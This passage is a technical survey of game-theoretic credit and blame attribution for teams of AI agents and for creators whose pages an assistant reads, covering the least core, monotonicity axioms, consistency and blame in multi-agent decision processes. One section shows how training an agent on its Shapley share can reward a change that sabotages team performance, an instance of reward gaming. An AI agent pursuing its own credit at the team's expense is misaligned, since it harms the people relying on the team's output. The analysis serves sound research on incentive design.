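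They ranked training examples by value, removed the top examples in steps of 5%, and retrained the model. On synthetic data, accuracy fell faster when they used the least core, a sign that the examples it ranked highest were more important. In a replication, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you’ll love the core*, also found that the least core was better at identifying valuable examples. But Shapley estimates were as good or better at identifying bad ones, and on real images the differences were half a percentage point or less. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) reports that the least core did better on other datasets, but the Shapley value did better on data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers.

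These tests measure how well a ranking finds useful data. Contributors can't withdraw their data in them, so they don't test the economic argument for the core.

### Paying creators whose work a model reads

*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) applies the argument to creators whose work enters a model's context window, the material the model can see when it answers. For example, an assistant might read 32 web pages to answer a question. For any subset S of those pages, v(S) is the reward the answer would have earned if the assistant had read only the pages in S. The full set has a value of 1 and the empty set 0, and another call to a language model judges the answers from the other subsets.

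With u_i as creator i's share, their linear program is:

- minimise ε
- subject to Σ u_i = 1 and 0 ≤ u_i ≤ 1
- and, for every subset S, Σ_{i∈S} u_i ≥ v(S) − ε.

The smallest ε, called the deficit, is the most that any group falls short of what it could earn on its own. If several divisions achieve this deficit, the one with the smallest sum of squares is chosen.

The judge makes mistakes, so the platform knows only an estimate v̂ of v. Harris and colleagues bound how much these mistakes can change the deficit. Each way of drawing subsets at random that includes every creator with the same probability gives an average size for the judge's error. The true and estimated deficits differ by at most the largest such average. The proof uses the same duality as the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, with probabilities in place of the fractions of a day.

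The bound has to consider all these distributions because a judge can be right about nearly every subset and still get the deficit badly wrong. Suppose the creators form two halves, A and B, and an answer is correct only if the assistant has read everything in A. The true deficit is 0, because A's members can receive the whole reward. Now suppose the judge also accepts answers based on everything in B. Each half now appears able to earn 1 alone, so the best division gives each half 1/2, and the estimated deficit is 1/2. (The paper's formula for this judge has "and" where its result requires "or".)

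With 32 creators, the judge is wrong about only 65,535 of about 4.3 billion subsets. An auditor who tested 10,000 random subsets would miss the problem about 86% of the time. The bound detects the problem because choosing A or B with equal probability includes every creator half the time, and the judge is wrong about B.

Listing billions of constraints isn't practical, so Harris and colleagues use constraint generation:

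1. Start with a small number of subsets.
2. Find the best division for those subsets.
3. Search for a subset that this division underpays by more than ε.
4. Add that subset's constraint and solve again, stopping when the search finds no more.

The search can sample subsets at random or use a language model to suggest groups that may be getting less than they could earn alone. If every answer is either right or wrong, and adding pages never makes a right answer wrong, the search only needs to check groups that produce a right answer but wouldn't if any page were removed. Any larger group that contains one of these receives at least as much, so its constraint is met too.

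Harris and colleagues tested the method on questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a web research benchmark, and on questions they generated themselves. Each set had 32 questions, and in the main test each question came with 32 documents. Some documents were enough on their own to answer the question, some supplied part of the answer, and others were irrelevant. Checking one subset of documents took two calls to a language model, one to answer the question and one to grade the answer.

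They measured the deficit on 4,096 other random subsets, ignoring the worst 1% to limit the effect of grading errors. On BrowseComp-Plus, constraint generation with random search had a deficit of about 0.64, the same as Yan and Procaccia's sampling method, but used a median of about 2,200 calls instead of 8,192. On the generated questions, the deficits were 0.47 and 0.48. When a language model proposed the underpaid groups, the method needed a median of 64 to 145 calls, but the deficits ranged from 0.51 to 0.80.

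The methods also made different mistakes. Yan and Procaccia's method gave some credit to 72% of irrelevant documents but missed only 3.6% of the documents that were enough to answer the question alone. The versions guided by a language model credited at most 2% of irrelevant documents but missed up to 47% of the sufficient ones, so a creator whose page answered the whole question could easily get nothing.

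These deficits are large. With a deficit of 0.64, a group whose pages could earn the whole reward gets only 36% of it. Better computation may not reduce them much, because redundancy alone can produce deficits of this size. If two pages can each answer the question alone, the least core gives each 1/2 and the deficit is 1/2. With three such pages, the deficit is 2/3. The Shapley value would give the same equal shares, so the least core has no advantage in these cases.

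### Who can actually leave?

A software agent that belongs to the operator can't quit, however low its share is. Its solo value still helps the operator see whether a smaller team would do better, but that depends on the coalition values, not on the shares. In the example with two harmful contributors, the operator should run the other four and earn 100 instead of 50, whatever credit anyone receives. Garrido-Merchán therefore calls the core a diagnostic, not a constraint, when one party owns all the agents. A developer can still use the nucleolus as a training signal, but the reason would have to be that it helps the agents learn.

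People and firms can leave, so individual rationality and the core matter for payments to them. The coalition values must then measure what they could earn elsewhere, minus the cost of leaving. If leaving costs any group 10, its members will stay as long as their shares total no more than 10 below what they could earn elsewhere before that cost. Here ε is the cost of leaving, so a deficit of 0.64 is stable only if leaving costs a group at least 64% of the whole reward.

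The values that Harris and colleagues use don't measure what a group could earn alone. A group of web creators may have pages that answer a question, but they can't earn the reward without an assistant to read the pages and a user to ask. If the platform counts as a contributor and there is no reward without it, any group of creators alone has a value of zero. Giving the platform everything is then in the core, provided that extra pages never lower the reward. If two pages each answer the whole question, this is the only division in the core, because the platform can earn the full reward with either page. Creators would then need some other protection, such as a legal right to payment or an agreement to negotiate together.

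The core has a drawback in larger teams, even when everyone can leave. A rule that always chooses a core division when one exists must sometimes reduce a contributor's share after that contributor's work improves.

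## Should better work always earn more?

Upgrading a contributor, such as a planner, might raise the reward of the whole team, the value of one pair, or the amount the contributor adds to every group it joins. Monotonicity axioms require that contributors don't lose credit after an improvement, but they differ in which improvements count.

### Four kinds of improvement

Let v be the coalition values before a change, w the values after it, and x_i contributor i's share.

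Aggregate monotonicity requires that no contributor receive less when the full team N earns more and every smaller group earns the same as before. Under that condition, w(N) ≥ v(N) implies x_i(w) ≥ x_i(v) for every contributor i. Suppose the planner (A), the coder (B) and the tester (C) get a message board that helps only when all three are working, and the full team's reward rises from 90 to 96. The Shapley value gives each agent 2 more. Endowment monotonicity is the corresponding axiom for claims problems.

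Coalitional monotonicity requires that if the value of one subset S rises from v(S) to w(S) and every other subset's value stays the same, then no member of S receives less, so x_i(w) ≥ x_i(v) for every i in S. Suppose A and C learn to work better without B, which raises their value as a pair from 50 to 62. Under the Shapley value, A and C gain 2 each and B loses 4. The axiom allows B's loss because B isn't in the pair.

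Under strong monotonicity, a contributor's share depends only on its own marginal contributions. If w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for every subset S without i, then x_i(w) ≥ x_i(v), even if the team reward falls. Suppose B gets worse, so that every group containing B earns 10 less. A's marginal contributions stay the same, so its share must too. The Shapley value keeps A's share at 46.7 and deducts the whole loss from B's, while an equal split would cut A's share from 30 to 26.7.

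A rule that satisfies strong monotonicity also satisfies the other two, because when only v(S) rises, each member of S has one larger marginal contribution and no smaller ones.

Performance monotonicity compares two policies, π_i and π_i′, that contributor i could follow. Let J(π_i, π_−i) be the expected return when i follows π_i and the others follow π_−i. If J(π_i′, π_−i) ≥ J(π_i, π_−i), then i's share must be at least as large under π_i′ as under π_i. For example, if a new prompt helps B pass more tests with the same planner and tester, B's credit can't fall. This holds even if the new prompt makes B worse at working alone, in which case strong monotonicity wouldn't protect B's share.

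### Why strong monotonicity leads to the Shapley value

Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies balance, symmetry and strong monotonicity. He did not have to assume additivity or the null-contributor axiom.

Under strong monotonicity, an agent's share depends only on its marginal contributions, so we can delete any joint gain it has no part in without changing its share. With the same breakdown of the team's 90 as before (A 20, B 10, AB 30, AC 30, BC 10, ABC −10), A's share follows in four steps:

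1. Delete the two gains that don't involve A, which are B's 10 and the 10 for B and C. A's share stays the same, and the total is now 70.
2. To find B's share of this 70, delete the gains that don't involve B. This leaves 30 for A and B, and −10 for all three, a total of 20.
3. C has a part only in the −10, which three interchangeable agents would split equally, so C gets −3.3. A and B are interchangeable, so they split the other 23.3 and get 11.7 each.
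4. B therefore gets 11.7 of the 70, and by the same argument so does C. A gets the remaining 46.7, which is its Shapley value.

### Why core rules can punish improvement

Young also proved in 1985 that, with five or more contributors, no rule that always picks from a non-empty core is coalitionally monotonic. Housman and Clark (1998), in *Core and monotonic allocation methods*, extended the result to four contributors but found infinitely many coalitionally monotonic core rules for three.

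*Monotonic core solutions* (Arin, 2010) gives games that make the argument short. Suppose planners 1 and 2 work with coders 3 and 4. Either planner can work with either coder to finish one program worth 12. A group of three can still finish only one, but all four can finish two, worth 24 in total.

Now suppose planner 2 and the two coders find a way to finish both programs without planner 1. This raises the value the three can produce together from 12 to 24, so planner 1 gets nothing in the core. Either coder could earn 12 with planner 1, so each coder must get 12, which leaves planner 2 with nothing. Planner 2 took part in the improvement, so coalitional monotonicity requires that its share not fall, which means its share must already have been 0 before the improvement.

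The same argument applies to the other three agents, since each belongs to a trio whose improvement would leave it with nothing. All four original shares must therefore have been 0, but they had to sum to 24. If the rule had started with an equal split, planner 2's share would have dropped from 6 to 0.

These cores shrink to a single division after the improvement, but the result doesn't depend on that. Izquierdo and Rafels, in *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, use games with larger cores. For instance, suppose the pairs 1–3 and 2–4 earn 12, and the pairs 1–4 and 2–3 earn 8. If agents 1, 2 and 3 learn to earn 24 without coder 4, the core allows coder 3 anything from 0 to 4. If improving can't lower an agent's reward, coder 3 can't have had more than 4 before, and similar improvements put the same limit on everyone else. The four agents could then have had at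 most 16 in total, but the team had 24 to divide.

The improving group's total doesn't fall in these examples. In the first, the coders end up with all 24 and could compensate planner 2 if the agents had separate owners. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* notes that nearly all known rules protect a group's total in this way. But a training algorithm gives each agent its own signal, and the coders can't pass part of theirs to planner 2. The game theorist Martin Shubik considered the full axiom essential for preventing "corporate idiocy" when a firm divides its costs. Izquierdo and Rafels quote Maschler's advice that anyone who finds monotonicity essential "should sometimes discard the core".

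Convex games avoid the conflict because the Shapley value lies in their core and is strongly monotonic. *Monotonicity of Social Optima With Respect to Participation Constraints* (Hougaard, Keiding and Østerdal, 2002) reports that the core division with the smallest sum of squares is also coalitionally monotonic in convex games. The nucleolus is not coalitionally monotonic even in these games, since someone's share can fall when only the full team's reward rises.

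A rule that uses the Shapley value in convex games and some other core rule elsewhere can cut a contributor's share when the team earns more, as Arin's counterexample shows. Suppose a planner and any two of three reviewers earn 4, and the full team also earns 4. The team can do without any one reviewer, so the planner gets all 4 in the core. If the full team's reward then doubles to 8, the game becomes convex, and the planner's share falls to its Shapley value of 3.

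Always choosing the core division with the smallest sum of squares also fails, because a contributor can receive less when the team earns more. Suppose A earns 4 alone, B and C earn 2 each alone, A earns 7 with either of them, and B and C earn 4 together. If the full team earns 9, the only core division is (5, 2, 2). If it earns 10, the core division with the smallest sum of squares is (4, 3, 3), so A's reward falls by 1. Hougaard and colleagues prove that, with three or more contributors, every rule that maximises a smooth, strictly concave measure of social welfare over the core has this problem.

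The per capita nucleolus, which divides each group's margin by the number of its members, satisfies aggregate monotonicity, so no agent's share falls when only the team's reward rises. But an agent's share can fall when the value of a smaller group rises too. In a six-agent example of Arin's, the team's reward rises from 10 to 12, and the value of one group of five rises from 4 to 8. An indispensable agent who belongs to that group sees its share fall from 5 to 4.1. Other core rules are monotonic whenever one agent is indispensable, as an orchestrator may be in a team of language models.

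### A share that rises as the team does worse

The Shapley value satisfies the first three axioms but not performance monotonicity. Suppose A plans and B codes. Neither earns anything alone, and together they earn 10, so each gets 5. A then starts writing its own code, which earns 6 when A works alone. B alone still earns 0. When they work together, the two versions of the code clash and the reward falls to 8. The Shapley value now gives A 7 and B 1, so A gets more even though the team earns less.

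| | A alone | B alone | A and B | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only plans | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| A also codes | 6 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

A's share is half of v(A) + v(AB) − v(B), so an extra point of solo performance raises it as much as an extra point of team reward. Strong monotonicity doesn't apply, because A now adds more when alone and less when joining B. An algorithm that trained A on its Shapley value would reinforce the change, even though it lowers the team's reward by 2.

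*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* argues that sabotage can't raise an agent's own Shapley share because it shrinks the total to be divided. But in this example, A's share grows by 40% even though the total shrinks by 20%.

### Blame for lost return

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) introduced performance monotonicity in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. They divide blame for the return a team failed to earn. Their model is a multi-agent Markov decision process, in which the agents' joint action in each state determines the reward and the probability of each possible next state.

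If the agents follow the joint policy π and the best possible joint policy is π*, the lost return is Δ = J(π*) − J(π). For a subset S, Δ_S is the most its members could add to the return by changing their policies while the other agents kept theirs. These values form a coalitional game in which joining a coalition means switching to better behaviour. A null contributor is an agent whose switch would help no group. Performance monotonicity requires that an agent's blame not increase when its behaviour raises the return.

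Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can satisfy balance, symmetry, the null-contributor axiom and performance monotonicity together. Their proof uses two agents that each choose 0, 1 or 2 once, with these team rewards:

| | B chooses 0 | B chooses 1 | B chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chooses 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| A chooses 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A chooses 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

If both choose 0, the team loses 2, and either agent could have prevented the loss by choosing 2. They are interchangeable, so each gets blame of 1. If A chooses 1 instead, the reward rises to 0.9. Now B can't change the reward by itself, while A could still raise it to 2, so B is a null contributor and A takes all the blame for the remaining loss of 1.1. A's change improved the result, yet its blame rose from 1 to 1.1.

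The proof doesn't need symmetry. If B had chosen 1 while A stayed at 0, B's blame would have been 1.1. Performance monotonicity therefore requires each agent's blame to be at least 1.1 when both choose 0, but that adds up to at least 2.2, which is more than the loss of 2.

The same conflict arises for credit. Suppose either agent can do the whole job alone for a reward of 9, or the two can cooperate for a reward of 10. An agent that tries to cooperate without a partner earns nothing. If A works alone while B tries to cooperate, B contributes nothing, so A gets all 9. If A then switches to cooperating, the reward rises to 10, so A must still get at least 9. By the same argument, B must also get at least 9, but the total is only 10.

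Any rule therefore has to give up balance, the null-contributor axiom or performance monotonicity:

| Rule | Balance | Null contributor | Aggregate | Coalitional | Strong | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Shapley value | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Nucleolus | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

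The last entry for leave-one-out assumes that the reward without an agent doesn't depend on how that agent behaves when present.

### Average participation

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. For every non-empty subset, it divides Δ_S equally among the members that aren't null, then averages the results over all 2ⁿ − 1 subsets. Agent i's blame is

β_i = 1/(2ⁿ − 1) × Σ_S [c_i/(1 + Σ_{j∈S} c_j)] × Δ_{S ∪ {i}},

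where the outer sum runs over the subsets S without i, and c_j is 0 if agent j is null and 1 otherwise.

The rule replaces balance with average balance, which requires total blame to equal the average of Δ_S over all non-empty subsets. It is the only method that satisfies this axiom, symmetry, the null-contributor axiom and two further monotonicity axioms, which compare situations in which the same agents are null. Under the first, agent j's blame can't fall if every group containing j could have improved the return by at least as much as before. Under the second, j's blame must rise by at least as much as k's if the possible improvements have grown at least as much for groups with j as for the corresponding groups with k.

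Average participation satisfies performance monotonicity as long as a change in behaviour doesn't alter which agents are null. If A behaves better, the best return that a group containing A could reach stays the same, because A would switch policy in that group anyway. The actual return rises, so every group containing A has less room for improvement. A's blame depends only on those groups, so it falls. The Shapley value also subtracts the improvement available to groups without A, which may shrink even more, so A's blame can rise.

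In the two-agent proof, average participation lowers A's blame from 1 to 0.73. But if every 0.9 in the table were 0.1, A's move from 0 to 1 would raise its blame from 1 to 1.27. The move makes B null, so A no longer shares the blame with B for the loss the two could have prevented together.

All these methods judge behaviour only by its consequences. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a crash in which one driver ran a stop sign but could not have avoided the collision afterwards, while the other obeyed the law but could have avoided it by speeding. Judging by consequences puts more blame on the driver who obeyed the law. This may be the right training signal if the reward already includes penalties for breaking rules, but it is hard to defend as a legal judgement.

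### What happened in the experiments

The first experiment tested performance monotonicity in an 8 × 8 grid where two agents steer one actor towards a goal. A1 chooses the moves, and A2 can replace a move with a better one at a penalty of 0.05. A2 used a model of how often A1 makes mistakes to learn when to intervene, and the experimenters varied the model's accuracy.

A2 does best for the team when its model of its partner is correct, so a performance-monotonic method should blame it least in that case. Average participation did this, as did the simpler method of blaming each agent for the amount it could have added by changing only its own policy (Δ_i). The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, which are identical for two agents, did not, so under them A2 could reduce its blame by acting on a false belief about its partner.

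The second experiment tested how the methods handle coordination. Four agents moved through a graph, choosing the upper or lower level at each step. They earned 1 if enough of them chose the lower level and lost 1 otherwise, but their policies always chose the upper level. The agents had weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and success required a total weight of 1, 7, 9 or 10 on the lower level, which takes at least one, two, three or four agents. A further method, max-efficient rationality, assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group S for more than Δ_S. As a percentage of the lost return, these weights give the following total blame:

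| Agents needed | Max-efficient rationality | Own improvement (Δ_i) | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 125 | 33 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 13 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 7 |

When success takes two or more agents, no agent can improve the result alone, so two of the methods assign no blame for a complete failure. Average participation still assigns some blame, but very little when all four agents have to change together. A method that satisfies performance monotonicity may therefore give little guidance about failures of coordination.

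### Blame when behaviour is uncertain

An auditor usually has to estimate the agents' policies from records. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that an agent shouldn't be blamed more because of this uncertainty than it would be if its policy were known. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the English jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

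They compare three ways of computing Shapley blame from a set of plausible policies. The simplest uses a single best estimate and typically blamed agents too much in their tests, especially when uncertainty was high. The second uses the plausible joint policy with the highest return. This keeps total blame from exceeding the true loss, but it can still blame an individual agent too much. The third finds each agent's lowest blame over all plausible policies, or a lower bound on it, which guarantees Blackstone consistency. For the four-agent graph, the third method took about 92 seconds instead of 2.

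But the protection also reduces blame as uncertainty grows, which weakens the incentive to improve. Among the Blackstone-consistent versions, average participation stayed closest to the blame it would assign with full information, while the Shapley version assigned more blame in total. The blame assigned by max-efficient rationality and Δ_i fell to zero even when the possible errors were small.

Small errors in the estimated blame cause only small violations of the axioms. If the estimated and true blame differ by at most ε in total, balance, symmetry and the null-contributor axiom hold to within ε. Monotonicity axioms hold to within 2ε, because they compare two estimates that can be wrong in opposite directions.

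### From blame to later attribution methods

Triantafyllou later turned from policies to particular events. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) search for the actions that actually caused an outcome and assign responsibility based on those actions.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides the effect that changing one action would have had. In a simulated case, a clinician and an AI assistant fail to save a patient with sepsis, and overriding the AI at step 10 would have given an 82% chance of success. The two agents' later decisions account for 45.6% of this effect, and the patient's condition accounts for the rest. The paper uses the Shapley value to divide the agents' part and justifies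 it with Young's theorem, using axioms that don't include performance monotonicity.

Performance monotonicity is also not among the four axioms that *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses to justify Shapley values for the actions that lead to a disaster. The leave-one-out credit in *Who Deserves the Reward?* does satisfy it, provided that what an agent did doesn't affect the run without that agent.

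In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) also measure possible improvements, but in teams of language models. One change they test is giving each agent an optimised prompt. The value of a subset of agents is the team's success rate when only those agents use their new prompts. This resembles Δ_S, with a better prompt in place of the best policy, but unlike Δ_S, the value can fall as more agents get new prompts. On PlanCraft, a planning benchmark based on Minecraft, the team succeeded on 44.2% of tasks when three agents had new prompts and on 41.5% when all five or six did.

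Measuring the effect of a new prompt identified the agent most worth improving better than measuring the effect of removal did. When the agent was chosen by its Shapley value under removal and then given a new prompt, the average success rate across four benchmarks was 44.2%. When it was chosen by the effect of the new prompt itself, the rate was 48.0% if that effect was measured while the other agents kept their old prompts, and 49.1% if it was measured with Shapley values. The first of these two measurements used 79% fewer tokens than the second.

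Whether an agent's work has improved also depends on what the score measures. Lu and colleagues replaced the models behind individual agents in a medical team and measured both diagnostic accuracy and ethical reasoning. A new model for the specialist slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, more than any other replacement did. Performance monotonicity would forbid increasing the specialist's blame if the return measured ethics, but would forbid reducing it if the return measured accuracy.

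## Should the division hold when some contributors leave?

Contributors don't always collect their shares at the same time. After the program earns its 90, the tester's owner might take its share and leave, and the owners of the planner (A) and the coder (B) would divide the rest later. Consistency requires that the same rule, applied to what is left, give A and B the same shares as before.

C takes its share but leaves its work in the program. If C also withdrew its work, the reward would fall to 60, and consistency would not apply.

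### Leaving with part of a disputed amount

In a claims problem, the contributors who stay keep their claims, and the amount to divide falls by what the others took. If A, B and C claim 70, 40 and 30 from a reward of 90, the Talmud rule awards them 52.5, 22.5 and 15. After C leaves with 15, A and B divide 75. B doesn't claim 35 of the 75 and A doesn't claim 5, so A gets the 35, B gets the 5, and they split the remaining 35 equally. They again get 52.5 and 22.5.

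Random arrival fails the test. If C leaves first with its 18.3, dividing the remaining 71.7 gives A 50.8 and B 20.8, instead of 48.3 and 23.3. If B leaves first, A's award rises to 51.7 and C's falls to 15. If A leaves first, B's award rises to 25.8 and C's falls to 15.8. In each case, the remaining contributor with the larger claim gains at the expense of the one with the smaller claim, so C's owner has a reason to settle early.

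Aumann and Maschler, in *Game theoretic analysis of a bankruptcy problem from the Talmud* (1985), showed that if concede-and-divide is the rule for two contributors, only one division of any amount passes this test for every pair. Suppose two different divisions of the 90 both passed. Some contributor i would get more in the second than in the first, and some contributor j would get less. But under concede-and-divide, neither member of a pair loses when the pair's total rises. If i and j together get at least as much in the second division, j can't get less. If they together get less, i can't get more. So two different divisions can't both pass, and the Talmud rule gives the one that does.

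The proportional, equal awards and equal losses rules are consistent for a simpler reason. Each calculates a contributor's award from that contributor's claim and one number, λ, shared by everyone. After C leaves, the same λ still makes the other awards sum to what is left. Economists call a rule parametric if it has the form x_i = f(c_i, λ), where f is continuous, never falls as λ rises, and runs from zero to the full claim. Thomson notes that the Talmud rule is also parametric.

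Peyton Young proved in 1987 that the parametric rules are the only continuous, consistent rules that give equal claims equal awards. Roughly, under a consistent rule, you can work out the award for a claim of 70 from the award for a claim of 40, whoever else is in the group, and λ stands for that common level. Consistency therefore excludes random arrival but doesn't help to choose among the other four rules.

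For AI agents, it is less obvious that the claims should stay the same. If B can still use C's work for 15, B would earn 20 − 15 = 5 without A, so A's leave-one-out claim on the remaining 75 is still 70. If B can't use C's work, it would earn 10 without A, and A's claim falls to 65. By the same reasoning, B's claim rises from 40 to 55.

### What can A and B still do with C's work?

In a coalitional game, A and B have 90 − x_C to divide after C leaves. The rule also requires the amount each could earn without the other. A reduced game is the table of coalition values for the contributors who remain. *A Survey of Consistency Properties in Cooperative Game Theory* (Driessen, 1991) compares several ways to construct it.

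Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell assume A can use C's work without B, but must give C whatever the rule would give it in a team of just A and C. Under the Shapley value, C would get 15 of the 50 the pair earns, leaving A with 35. In a team of B and C, C would get 5 of the 20, leaving B with 15.

Morton Davis and Michael Maschler assume instead that A and B can each either work with C, giving it the same share it received in the full team, or work without it. Under the nucleolus, this share is 15. A works with C, because that leaves A with 50 − 15 = 35, more than the 20 it earns alone. B works without C, because working with C would leave B with 20 − 15 = 5, less than the 10 it earns alone.

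Both rules divide a two-person reward in the same way, giving each contributor its solo value and half of what remains. Combining each rule with each reduced game gives:

| Rule | Reduced game | A alone | B alone | A and B | New shares | Old shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Hart–Mas-Colell | 35 | 15 | 73.3 | 46.7, 26.7 | 46.7, 26.7 |
| Shapley value | Davis–Maschler | 33.3 | 10 | 73.3 | 48.3, 25 | 46.7, 26.7 |
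| Nucleolus | Hart–Mas-Colell | 35 | 15 | 75 | 47.5, 27.5 | 50, 25 |
| Nucleolus | Davis–Maschler | 35 | 10 | 75 | 50, 25 | 50, 25 |

Each rule is consistent under one assumption and inconsistent under the other. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies Hart–Mas-Colell consistency and splits the surplus equally between two contributors. A. I. Sobolev proved that the nucleolus is the only symmetric rule that satisfies Davis–Maschler consistency and adjusts in the obvious way when the unit of reward changes or a contributor gets a fixed bonus. (Driessen calls this version the prenucleolus, because it also considers divisions that aren't individually rational.)

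So the choice between the two rules depends partly on how C's owner prices its work. There is a case for the Shapley value if the price depends on the buyer, and for the nucleolus if everyone pays the same price.

Consistency can also be used to find the Shapley value without averaging over orders. When C leaves, A's and B's solo values are 35 and 15, and splitting the rest equally keeps their shares 20 apart. When A leaves, the same calculation gives B and C solo values of 25 and 15, so their shares are 10 apart. The only shares for A, B and C that have these differences and sum to 90 are 46.7, 26.7 and 16.7.

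Sobolev found another reduced game that preserves the Shapley value. In this game, C is equally likely to join A or B and takes its full-team share of 16.7. A's solo value is then the average of 50 − 16.7, if C joins A, and 20, if it doesn't. That average is 26.7, and B's solo value is 6.7. Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025) note in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities* that this version doesn't need C's share in any smaller team.

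If C takes its work away as well, the relevant axiom is balanced contributions, which requires that C's departure reduce A's share by as much as A's departure would reduce C's. Under the Shapley value, both lose 11.7: A's share falls from 46.7 to 35 without C, and C's falls from 16.7 to 5 without A. Roger Myerson proved in 1980 that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies both this axiom and balance.

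Hart and Mas-Colell's *Potential, Value, and Consistency* gives a convenient way to track such changes. It assigns each team a number called its potential. Each member's share is their marginal contribution to the potential, and the potentials are chosen so that these shares sum to the team's reward. The potential is 61.7 for the full team, 45 for A and B, 35 for A and C, 15 for B and C, and 10 for B alone. A's share is 61.7 − 15 = 46.7. If C leaves, it becomes 45 − 10 = 35.

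A departing contributor might also join a competitor and change what the others can earn. To account for this, Casajus and colleagues average over what the outsiders might do. For example, if A alone earned 20 when B and C worked separately but 10 when they teamed up, A's value alone would be 15. The Shapley value of the averaged game is the only rule that satisfies their extended version of Hart–Mas-Colell consistency and splits two-person surpluses equally.

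### Can a core division also be consistent?

The core as a whole satisfies Davis–Maschler consistency, because any core division remains in the core when some contributors leave with their shares. The difficulty is always choosing a single division from it. Calleja and Llerena Garrés (2017) consider two more reduced games in *Rationality, aggregate monotonicity and consistency in cooperative games*. Under projected consistency, smaller groups of the remaining contributors can't use the leavers' work. Under complement consistency, they always use it and give the leavers their original shares.

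Calleja and Llerena Garrés show that no rule can combine any of the following:

- core selection (always choosing a core division when one exists) and projected consistency
- core selection and complement consistency
- core selection, Davis–Maschler consistency and aggregate monotonicity.

An earlier example proves the projected case. If a program worth 1 needs A and either B or C, the core gives A everything. When C leaves with 0, A and B have 1 to divide, and neither can earn anything alone. For the division to hold, the rule must give all of it to A. Now suppose the program needs B and either A or C. The core gives B everything, C again leaves with 0, and A and B face the same two-person problem. The rule must now give all of it to B, which contradicts the first case.

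The third conflict arises only when core selection, Davis–Maschler consistency and aggregate monotonicity are all required. The nucleolus satisfies the first two but not aggregate monotonicity. The per capita nucleolus satisfies aggregate monotonicity and selects from the core, so it can't be Davis–Maschler consistent.

Individual rationality is easier to accommodate. Calleja and Llerena Garrés find that a rule can satisfy it together with projected consistency and aggregate monotonicity. For instance, a rule could give each contributor its solo value plus an equal share of the surplus, so that the three agents receive 40, 30 and 20. If C leaves with 20, the same rule divides the remaining 70 into 40 and 30. But the rule does not depend on what pairs can earn, so its divisions can lie outside the core.

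Core selection, Davis–Maschler consistency and aggregate monotonicity do not conflict in convex games, at least when all but two contributors leave. *Axiomatizations of Dutta-Ray's egalitarian solution on the domain of convex games* (2021) shows that the egalitarian core division satisfies all three in this case, along with the two-person form of Hart–Mas-Colell consistency. In the planner's team, this division is (30, 30, 30). After C leaves with 30, applying it to either reduced game gives A and B 30 each.

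### When several contributors claim the same work

Ordinary consistency suits debts better than credit for work, because paying one debt doesn't make the others smaller. But if two agents worked on the same line of code, rewarding one reduces what the other can claim.

Suppose a program has 240 lines, each worth one point. The log shows that A worked on all of them and that B and C worked on 120 each, but not which 120. With a complete log, we could split each point equally among the agents that worked on the line, and this split is the Shapley value. If B and C worked on the same lines, A would get 160 points and B and C would get 40 each. If they worked on different lines, A would get 120 and B and C would get 60 each.

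The maximum-entropy rule of Abraham and Avraham-Re'em assumes neither extreme. Here it treats B's and C's work as unrelated, so 60 lines belong to A alone, 60 to A and B, 60 to A and C, and 60 to all three. Splitting each set equally gives A 60 + 30 + 30 + 20 = 140 lines, and B and C 50 each. These shares, (7/12, 5/24, 5/24), match the division that the Talmudist Diskin proposed in 1902 for a garment claimed in the proportions (1, 1/2, 1/2). The Talmud rule gives (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which is the result of equal splitting if B and C never worked on the same line.

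In other cases, no possible log would justify the Talmud rule's division. For example, if B also worked on all 240 lines, C must have shared its 120 lines with both others and should get 40, but the Talmud rule gives C 60.

If C leaves with its 50 points under the maximum-entropy rule, 190 remain. Under ordinary consistency, B's claim stays at 120, so its share rises from 50 to 60. But 20 of C's points came from lines that B had also worked on, so only 100 points remain on B's lines. If A and B split those equally, B gets 50, as before. The division changes only because ordinary consistency doesn't reduce B's claim.

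Abraham and Avraham-Re'em therefore propose resource consistency, which divides the work into parts instead of removing contributors. The rule is applied separately to the lines that B worked on and the lines that it didn't, and each agent's two awards must add up to its original award. In the example, C worked on half of each part:

| Lines | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's 120 lines | 50 | 50 | 20 |
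| The other 120 lines | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 140 | 50 | 50 |

In general, the log doesn't show how much of the others' work falls in each part. The axiom requires only that the others' claims keep their relative sizes within each part and their totals across both. Only the maximum-entropy rule satisfies this axiom, balance, and symmetry while giving nothing to contributors with no claim.

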